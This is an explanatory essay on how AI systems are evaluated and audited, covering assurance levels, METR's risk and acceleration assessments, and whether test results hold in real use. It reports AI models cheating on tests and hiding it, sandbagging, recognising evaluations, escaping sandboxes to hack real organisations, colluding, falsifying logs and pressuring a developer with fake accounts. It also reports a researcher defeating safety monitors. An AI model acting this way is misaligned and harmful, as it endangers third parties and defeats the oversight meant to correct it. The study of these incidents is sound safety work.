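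Part of that gap comes from how Reuel and colleagues built the sample. They included developers' reports even when those didn't mention a topic, but found outside studies by searching for the topics. The scores measure disclosure, so a detailed account of a poor test could earn a 3.

Comparing developers' own reports over time avoids the sampling problem. Their average score for reporting environmental impact fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the same quarter of 2025, though the earlier figure covers only four models. Outsiders cannot easily fill this gap, because they need the developer's data to work out energy use. The same is true of labour conditions, which only 8% of developers' release reports mentioned. In one of ten interviews with people from companies and nonprofits that build models, an interviewee said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and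 that companies preferred to report nothing.

All seven topics concern the model and how its developer built it. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects on people and society, so a developer could score 3 on everything without studying any users. Evidence about those effects is scarce in education, for example. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reports that of 1,686 papers in a Stanford University collection on AI in education, only 52 tested the effect of a specific intervention, and ten of those studies took place in US schools.

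### Whether so wide a scope is workable

A defender of the narrow view can object that nobody could finish all this before a release. In a post on lessons from the biology trial, METR (2026) says companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it. The trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out during its eight weeks of laboratory work. It is also not obvious how to standardise such work, since the outcomes that matter in a Nairobi clinic differ from those that matter in a Chinese school, or when to stop adding to a list of possible effects on society.

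Weidinger and colleagues say that work on all three layers of evaluation can run in parallel, with developers mainly responsible for capability, application makers for human interaction, and governments and other outside bodies for systemic impact. METR proposes running benchmarks at every release and trials about twice a year, partly to check whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do. It puts the cost of the biology trial at $1.9 million and that of LAB-Bench, a leading biology benchmark, at $2.9 million. It considers the supply of skilled staff a greater constraint than money.

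Human studies can happen before a model's release. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of how much an unreleased model helped people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable teams.

Evaluations can also be standardised if the standard governs how to run a study and lets people who know the setting choose which outcome to measure. Drug regulators, for example, can require trials to have a control group and a plan written in advance, even though the drugs treat different diseases. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) draws on drug development, aerospace and transport to argue that AI needs measures that apply to real-world performance, and that evaluators should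 keep refining them.

Spreading the work over time also means that people use the system before the slower results arrive. METR accepts this only where the developer can reverse a release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. For example, a company that hosts its own medical chatbot can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds problems. But once people have downloaded a model's published weights, the company cannot recall the copies, so a trial of whether the model helps beginners make a virus has to come before publication if it is to affect the decision.

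## Evaluation that includes the developer's own practices

A model can do harm while only its developer has it, so even a test that finishes before release can come too late. Staff run new models as agents on the company's own code, sometimes with broader permissions than any customer gets. A thief can copy the weights, and managers under pressure to launch can cut a test short. METR argued in January 2025 that testing models before deployment is therefore not an adequate way to manage risk. On this view, an evaluator has to examine a company's security, internal use of AI and decisions, as well as what its models can do.

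*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for this view. It focuses on "frontier" developers, whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best. Some of its authors work for evaluators such as Apollo Research and METR, whose role would grow if companies followed the paper's advice, although METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments.

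Their main argument is about what they call abstraction errors, in which someone examines one part of a company correctly and draws a wrong conclusion about the whole. An auditor might find the public chatbot well controlled while a research version with fewer restrictions runs inside the company. After the audit, engineers might also relax one of the chatbot's filters or give the model a new tool. Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help when other software splits the job into many small steps. A company can also guard its public product well but its training servers badly, so that a thief could take the weights and run the model without any safeguards. At least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen.

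Someone who prefers narrow tests could accept all of this and still argue that a clear statement of scope would stop people from reading too much into a test. That argument works for the chatbot that changes after its audit, but it helps less with the stolen weights, because no test of the model, however clearly labelled, would reveal that the servers were exposed.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine models and systems, computing hardware and who uses it for what, and governance, meaning who decides, by what process and under what incentives. This scope is wide, but it does not cover everything in the one that Weidinger and colleagues proposed. Brundage and colleagues include harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, but leave out slower changes to society, such as workers losing the skills for tasks they hand over to AI.

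### Evaluation, verification, assessment and audit

Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that "measures, characterizes, or analyzes" properties of AI models or systems, or of the organisations that operate them. Running a model on the Zero Energy network and studying how a company handled its last ten security incidents both count. Verification means checking whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a company's claim about how much computing power it used for a training run. An assessment is any activity that involves evaluation, verification or both.

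An audit is a more demanding kind of assessment. A qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard. In a *frontier AI audit*, a third party with deep access to non-public information must both verify the developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

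Suppose a developer claims that it tests every new model for hacking skill before staff may use it. An auditor could verify this by comparing the dates in the test logs with the dates when staff got access. Evaluating the practice means asking whether the tests are good and whether anyone acts on a bad result. A developer that runs a weak test on time for every model could pass the verification and still do badly in the evaluation.

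### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits differ in how much the auditors check for themselves, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how confident the auditors are in their conclusion, not how safe they found the company to be, so they could in principle reach a high level of assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

At **AAL-1 (limited assurance)**, a small team examines one system, typically for a few weeks. The team queries several versions of the model with safety filters on and off, runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities, reads a limited set of internal documents and interviews key staff. It trusts most of what the company tells it, including the company's account of how the model was trained. The team can find dangerous capabilities that show up under standard methods, and obvious gaps between the company's policies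 and its paperwork. It might conclude that in three weeks it found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. It could easily miss a capability that only sophisticated elicitation would reveal, or a model that the company never mentioned.

An **AAL-2 (moderate assurance)** audit takes months and covers company practices as well as one or more systems. Auditors get partial access to the models' inner workings, along with samples of training logs, records of past incidents and the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. They rerun some of the company's own tests, compare release decisions with the written policy, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This is enough to catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, and to conclude, for instance, that the company followed its release procedure for a particular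 product. But the auditors assume that the areas they sampled are typical of the rest and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

At **AAL-3**, the high-assurance level, the lead auditor stays for several years, with full access to every model and the authority to examine any system or decision. Automated monitoring tracks how models behave and where computing power goes, and auditors review major decisions as the company makes them. The auditors could then state that the company has done no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. They have to trust that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Even the employee-like access that METR received at Anthropic in October 2026 falls short of this level because it excludes model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

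At **AAL-4, very high assurance**, auditors assume that a well-resourced company may be trying to cheat. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, use tamper-evident records, take sample chips apart to look for interference and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this standard from arms control and think it might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Auditors could conclude that a company had kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion. They would still be assuming that well-studied cryptography has no unknown flaw and that nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat.

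In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable, and said that others had already piloted it. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets. They suggested early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, but both dates were very uncertain and depended on significant investment beginning soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They roughly estimated the cost at $300,000–600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two higher levels.

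### Could agents go rogue inside AI companies?

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is an example of an evaluation of companies. METR assessed whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Whether they could depends on what the agents can do, whether they would attempt it, and whether the company would stop them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) sets out the evidence on each point.

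METR judged the agents' ability using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's own infrastructure) and information from the companies about how they use agents. Agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks when assessing whether agents would attempt harm. It mostly studied real incidents from system cards, private reports by the companies and its own challenges. It rated each incident by how far the agent had overstepped its instructions and what the agent did to avoid detection. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent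 had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

To test the safeguards, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. This result makes the safeguards look weaker than they were, because the monitors couldn't see the researcher's notes. Models at the time had to write out long chains of reasoning, and METR judged that a monitor reading notes like the researcher's would have caught the plan almost immediately.

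METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. No single test could have supported this conclusion, since it combines facts about the models with facts about the companies' defences. It also relies partly on the companies' own statements, including that they had not deliberately trained the models' written reasoning to look legible.

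### How fast is Anthropic speeding up?

METR's second company-level study of the year was about research instead of safeguards. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any speedup came from AI helping to build AI. If progress accelerates, risks arrive sooner and everyone has less time to prepare.

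The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it saw. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output, spending on agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff, which avoided particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld relevant information in a small number of cases.

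METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence is an index of combined benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with Haiku 5.5, and Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic had not yet released. Someone with access only to public products could not have made that correction.

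The cause of the speed-up is harder to establish than the speed-up itself. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI use accounted for around 80% of the current acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

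The index measures tasks that are easy to grade, which is a weakness because progress on messier work may be slower. Still, METR found that Anthropic's own public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration", as NDTV reported in *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

Readers cannot check much of this for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

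### Producing facts and judging them

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks that accounts of auditing conflate two jobs that have little in common. These are fact generation, such as running a test, and evidence analysis, which is working out what the facts imply about risk. A security tester who breaks into a developer's servers has generated a fact. Somebody else may then have to judge how much danger it adds, given the model's abilities and who is likely to try to steal it.

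He finds it "pretty weird" that papers conflate the two so often, as *Frontier AI Auditing* does. The two plausibly require very different skills. He also suspects that in the period of greatest risk, outsiders should generate only a small share of the relevant facts, with the developer reporting the rest. Analysts would then be several steps removed from most of their evidence, and would gain little from having the security testers in the same organisation.

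Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation from verification, but this doesn't resolve the objection. Their definition of evaluation includes both measuring and analysing, and verifying a claim can require either. Someone who hears that an auditor "evaluated" a company's security still doesn't know whether the auditor attacked the servers or read a report by people who did.

Shlegeris uses the term "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as a criticism, for publishing a conclusion that relies on private facts missing from the report. A report that states those facts is not laundering, even if readers can't check them. By that definition, METR did some laundering in its November assessment, since it published the index results but not most of the evidence it found most informative. He also notes that assessors can withhold their own secrets instead of the company's, for example to keep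 test questions out of training data.

Evaluators also choose between judging present risk and judging whether a company is on track to handle later risks. Present risks may look inconsequential until shortly before they become severe, so an accurate report that risk is low today can be of little use. A correct judgement about preparedness is more useful, but it depends on contested predictions about what the later risks will be.

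Assessors also have to decide how to rate a company on something it won't disclose. If they make their best guess, a company that is doing worse than they expect gains by staying silent. If they assume the worst instead, they reward openness but may publish ratings that insiders know are wrong. AI Lab Watch, a project that rates AI developers, at first marked Google down on security for disclosing little, and some people at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible to them. Comparing companies involves a similar trade-off, because it puts pressure on the weakest developers but makes all of them warier of sharing information.

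Shlegeris uses these distinctions to classify more than a dozen projects, which involve very different kinds of work. For example, CAISI tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, METR reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates the maturity of companies' risk management.

| Project | Job | Conclusion relies on the company's private facts | Subject | Comparing developers |
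|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's DeepSeek tests | Generating facts | No | Present risk | Easy |
| METR's sabotage review | Analysing evidence | Yes | Present risk | Hard |
| SaferAI's ratings | Analysing evidence | No | Preparedness | Easy |

### Reasons to keep the jobs together

Shlegeris classifies the Frontier Risk Report as doing both jobs, and the report contains good evidence for combining them. Some agents cheated in METR's challenges, and METR used the cheating as evidence about how agents behave. An analyst who saw only the pass rates would have counted those runs as successes. The researcher who fooled Anthropic's monitors knew exactly what they had failed to watch, and the reassuring half of that finding depends on this knowledge.

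An analyst who can't obtain new facts may also be unable to reach a conclusion of their own. In May 2026 METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. In that role, METR could only say that the evidence was weak. By November it had the internal data to make its own estimate.

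But most of the data in November came from Anthropic, much as Shlegeris would predict. METR gained from being able to ask for raw figures and knowing how to analyse them, neither of which required it to generate the facts itself. So the case for combining the jobs is strong when what happened during a test matters as much as its score, and weaker when the evidence consists of company records. Brundage and colleagues also allow for some division of labour, with a lead auditor who hires specialists in fields such as security and biosafety and takes responsibility for the overall conclusion. Such an audit would answer much of Shlegeris's objection if its report showed which facts the auditors had produced, which the company had supplied, and what the lead auditor had inferred from them.

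### The risk of box-ticking

Brundage and colleagues list keeping auditing from becoming "a checkbox exercise" among their most urgent challenges. They note that auditors can easily drift, often unintentionally, towards what is best documented instead of what is most dangerous. A company could hold every release meeting and complete every form, yet approve a dangerous model because it had set its threshold too high. An AAL-2 auditor could then correctly report that the company had followed its release procedure.

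To prevent this, they want auditors to choose their own metrics instead of just validating the company's, and to widen the scope when problems appear. They also want findings to lapse automatically once their key assumptions no longer hold, and they propose a body to supervise the auditors. With this much discretion, auditors could examine quite different things in two audits at the same level, even though the levels were supposed to help outsiders judge how far to trust an audit's conclusions. The levels could also become part of the problem if customers start to treat "AAL-2" as a safety rating.

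METR's work at Anthropic shows that a checklist can miss flaws in a developer's risk reports. In both February and August 2026, Anthropic would have met a checklist requirement to publish a risk report on automated research, but METR read both reports and found fault with them.

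## Whether test results hold outside the test

Inspecting a company takes longer and usually costs more than running a benchmark. Much of that effort would be unnecessary if test results reliably predicted how a model behaves in real use. A test result has external validity if it also holds in real use. The narrow definition of an evaluation, as a set of tasks presented to a model, leaves out little that matters about the model if most results have external validity. Otherwise, an evaluation also needs evidence such as incident records and studies of real use.

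Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) that people who rely on a score assume that it reflects what the model can do, that the model can do the same in real work, and that the model won't cause damage along the way. Any of these assumptions can be wrong while the others are right.

### When cheating decides the score

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task did not allow. METR (2026) reported that it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up, and that the estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored the runs in which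 Sol cheated.

| How METR treats runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. More runs would narrow the intervals but would not show which row to believe. METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

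Sol is an extreme case of a common problem. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models through 475 hacking tests each, and all five cheated. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's cheating rate as 14.1%. More capable models did not cheat more, which AISI took as a sign that the behaviour comes mostly from how developers train models. When asked afterwards, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time.

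The US institute CAISI found much lower rates of cheating when it searched its old test records. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it was built. They found that models succeeded by cheating in 0.1–0.3% of runs on two public benchmarks and 4.8% on an internal one. These figures are lower bounds and include only successful cheating, whereas AISI counted attempts. A rate of 0.3% hardly affects an average, but 4.8% could easily reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

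### Models that suspect a test

Cheating mostly distorts estimates of what a model can do, while evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test, is a bigger problem for tests of what it tends to do. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that when AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

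The 96% figure does not by itself show that the test results are wrong. A model that suspected a test just as often during real work could not save its good behaviour for tests. The suspicion matters if it changes what the model does, and developers have published little about that. Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2 with tools that read a model's internal states, and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. But according to a critique by cheema on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic gave almost no indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

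OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that reasoned a lot about how they were being graded respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Most people would guess the opposite, that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. One possible reason is that a model has less cause to be careful when it thinks the situation isn't real.

Awareness of being tested can also lower a capability score. Kirgis and colleagues cite a transcript in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should deliberately get physics questions wrong because performing too well would bring a penalty. So evaluators can't correct for awareness by adjusting every result in the same direction.

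Good results are also hard to interpret. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed case. This is reassuring only to the extent that the models would have done the same in a real company. METR took some comfort from how obvious Sol's misbehaviour was, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional test before release cannot rule this out, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

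### What the tests missed in 2026

The most direct evidence that test results don't predict behavior outside the test came from accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI models running hacking tests with reduced safeguards got around the controls that kept them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and that roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

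OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, where it found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes these three, and Anthropic found a fourth in August. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it.

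Anthropic audits its models' behaviour before release. In September 2026, it conceded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the audits had given no warning of misalignment as severe as in these incidents. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

The tests had also failed to guide an important decision about Mythos 5. Anthropic trained one version with exercises that taught the model to accept failure when a task was impossible, and another without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Staff found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

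Small details of a test can greatly change its result. Anthropic replayed the moment when Opus 4.7 found the real company and varied the model's input. The model acted against the company in about 69% of unmodified replays, and in about 67% when researchers added evidence that the company was real. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and a forceful message from the operator cut it to zero. An evaluator who happened to include such a message would have reported that the model stays within bounds.

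Anthropic has since built simulations of the incidents. In one, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and in every harmful run the model's written reasoning correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. These percentages therefore don't estimate how often the models would do harm in real use.

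The newer models' better scores also have two possible explanations. AISI had its own incident with Mythos 5, and both AISI and Anthropic found it the most aggressive model they tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether later models improved because of better training or because they recognised the test. Either would produce better scores, so it's impossible to tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

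### Where results have carried over

The same incidents are good evidence that capability tests measure skills that models can also use outside the tests. Hacking exercises had indicated that these models could break into computer systems, and the models then broke into systems that nobody had built for a test. Claude used only basic techniques, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the break-in. The incidents don't show that the models could defeat a well-defended company.

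Tests of safeguards can show that a weakness exists. AISI has found a way around the protections of every system it has tested, and a bypass that works in a test is likely to work for an attacker with the same access. According to the UK government, the time AISI's experts needed to find a general bypass rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. How long a criminal would need is less certain, because that depends on the criminal's skill and patience.

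Even tests of behaviour are of some use. In OpenAI's comparison, models that scored better on the test also tended to behave better in production, although the rates in the test and in production differed. A developer could use such a test to choose between two models, but not to promise customers that an agent will ignore a warning less than once in a thousand tasks.

The narrow view is therefore much stronger on capability than on behaviour. One genuine success shows that a model has an ability, but good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how the model will behave in real use, and this evidence gets weaker as models get better at telling tests from real use.

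### Reading the transcripts

Defenders of testing reasonably reply that evaluators discard most of the information a test could give them. A typical benchmark for agents records only whether each run passed or failed. Kirgis and colleagues want evaluators to analyse the transcripts, or logs, as well.

Researchers analyzed logs from the airline section of τ-Bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers. One measure is the share of tasks that an agent completes five times out of five. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused this measure to understate the leading agents' performance by nearly 50%. The researchers also found failures in the logs that the score did not reflect and that would probably be catastrophic with real customers.

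Kirgis and colleagues collected other cases in which a score was misleading. A scoring bug made one Claude model look 16% weaker than it was, and overly strict marking made another look 17% weaker. Agents sometimes charged or refunded customers more than double the correct amount. On SWE-Bench, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software, the software's maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass. The score is an accurate measure of whether the code passed its tests, but it overstates how useful the model would be to a software team.

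How carefully an analyst has to work depends on the purpose of the analysis. Someone looking for rare disasters, such as an agent deleting a database, needs only a few confirmed cases and should worry most about missing one. Someone estimating how much cheating has inflated a score must also avoid false alarms. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) therefore makes defining the purpose the first step.

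The volume of material is a serious obstacle. NIST warns that spot checks can miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. After finding it, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The wider search found no other case as severe.

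Transcripts can also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts from the Hugging Face incident and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, though only on a small scale. A model's written reasoning can also mislead a reader. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the situation as not real, but flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Log analysis is a good way to find out why a model got its score, but it can't show what the model would have done in a situation that the test did not include.

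### Testing in the open world

Another remedy is to test the system on real tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluations in which an agent works on one or a few long, messy tasks, often using live services. People may step in when the agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested, and experts read the logs instead of computing an average score.

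In their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to write the code, sign the app, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and get through the review. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it lost track of where it had stored some credentials. The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on development and almost all the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review. The agent also invented a phone number for the review, which a pass/fail score would not have shown. The researchers told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, because app stores may soon have to handle large numbers of automated submissions.

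A coding benchmark would not have shown that an agent could get through the whole process. But one success does not show how often the agent would succeed, and with so few runs, luck can affect the results more than the difference between two agents does. Other teams can't repeat the experiment exactly, because websites change. Human help also makes it harder to tell how much the agent did by itself. Kapoor and colleagues accept these limits and present the method as a complement to benchmarks. It is best at giving early warning of what agents can do under favourable conditions.

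The App Store experiment was an evaluation even under a narrow definition, since it presented a task to a model. But it gave up comparability and repeatability to gain realism, and those are the qualities that people who favor the narrow definition try hardest to keep.

### Tests that do harm

Realistic tests can also harm people outside the test. AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise so that it would have the tools a real attacker has. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI then paused its most dangerous hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says AISI resumed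 most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening control of internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs tests and their environments.

Anthropic acknowledged in July that testing a model without its safeguards is safe only if evaluators contain the test. Its four incidents suggest that evaluators need to check whether a machine can reach the internet instead of relying on a prompt that says it can't. They should also tell the model which systems are in scope, which none of the prompts in those incidents did. Someone has to watch the runs as they happen, because Anthropic did not discover the January incident until August. The model also needs a way to stop. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon an impossible task, but the abort command failed, and the model went on to break into someone else's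 machine.

These precautions would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the models defeated existing controls. The more capable the model, the more an evaluator has to plan for the possibility that it may attack the test environment.

It seems better to define an evaluation by what it is meant to find out, and to place a duty of containment on whoever runs it, than to make containment part of the definition. Otherwise a badly contained test would not count as an evaluation and might escape any rule that uses the word, even though such tests most need rules. The duty of containment can conflict with accuracy, since a sealed environment is less like the real world and may be easier for a model to recognise as a test. For the most dangerous skills, evaluators may have to accept less realistic results.

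### Predictions that someone can check

Much of the disagreement about whether test results hold outside the test would shrink if evaluators recorded their predictions before a release and compared them with what happened. Some existing forecasts could be checked this way. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR tried to set an upper limit on the capabilities OpenAI might reach within six months, partly by extending the trend in time horizons. Checking a limit like this requires a sound measurement of later models, which METR could not get for GPT-5.6 Sol.

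Both forecasts concern future capabilities. To find out whether tests predict behaviour in use, an evaluator would have to register an expected rate for something that happens in use. Suppose the evaluator predicts that an agent will exceed its permissions once in 10,000 sessions. Over 100,000 independent sessions, that would mean about ten cases. Any number from 4 to 17 would be consistent with the prediction, but 40 would refute it. The evaluator should also register the definition of a violation at the same time, so that nobody can adjust it after seeing the count.

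The number of violations recorded depends on how many the monitors catch. If they catch half, ten recorded cases mean about twenty real ones, so the evaluator would also have to estimate how many they miss, for example by planting known cases. OpenAI also notes that users and tasks change over time, that safeguards block some actions before anyone can see where they would have led, and that a company's internal use may not resemble its customers' use. It avoids some of these problems by having different models continue the same real conversations, with identifying details removed. For agents, however, another model has to simulate the tool responses, and inconsistencies in them can reveal that the situation is artificial.

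A single successful prediction would prove little. If registered predictions held across several releases and more than one developer, there would be a good case for relying on tests alone for the behaviours they covered. If the tests ranked models correctly but their other predictions failed, they could still help a developer choose the safer of two candidates, but the developer would need other evidence to decide whether that candidate was safe enough to release.

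## Hard cases and a definition that could be shared

Registered predictions could show how far to trust a test, but they would not settle whether a company that has run one test has evaluated its AI. That depends on what the word covers, and three current definitions give different answers:

- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines an evaluation as "a set of tasks presented to a model".
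- Burden and colleagues define it as "measuring and anticipating the behavioural properties of AI systems and their societal impact", in order to inform decisions about their use.
- Brundage and colleagues include any activity that "measures, characterizes, or analyzes" a property of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it.

The Network's definition describes a thing, like an exam paper, while the other two describe work that somebody does. Only Burden and colleagues require a purpose, and only Brundage and colleagues include companies, though they don't mention society. The Network wrote its definition for a guide to automated tests, Burden and colleagues for choosing papers to survey, and Brundage and colleagues for a proposal on auditing, so none of the three was written for a statute.

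### The vocabulary of ISO and IEC

Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, publish joint standards for checking whether products, services and organisations meet stated requirements, which they call conformity assessment. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020) has separate names for activities that people in AI often call evaluation:

- **Testing** determines one or more characteristics of an object by following a procedure.
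- **Inspection** examines an object and determines whether it meets detailed requirements or, using professional judgement, general ones.
- **Verification** confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, while **validation** confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible.
- **Audit** means gathering information and evaluating it objectively to determine how far an object meets requirements that someone defined beforehand.
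- **Review** considers whether the earlier work was suitable and adequate.

The object can be a product, a dataset, a claim, a person or an organisation, so this vocabulary covers examining an AI company as well as its models.

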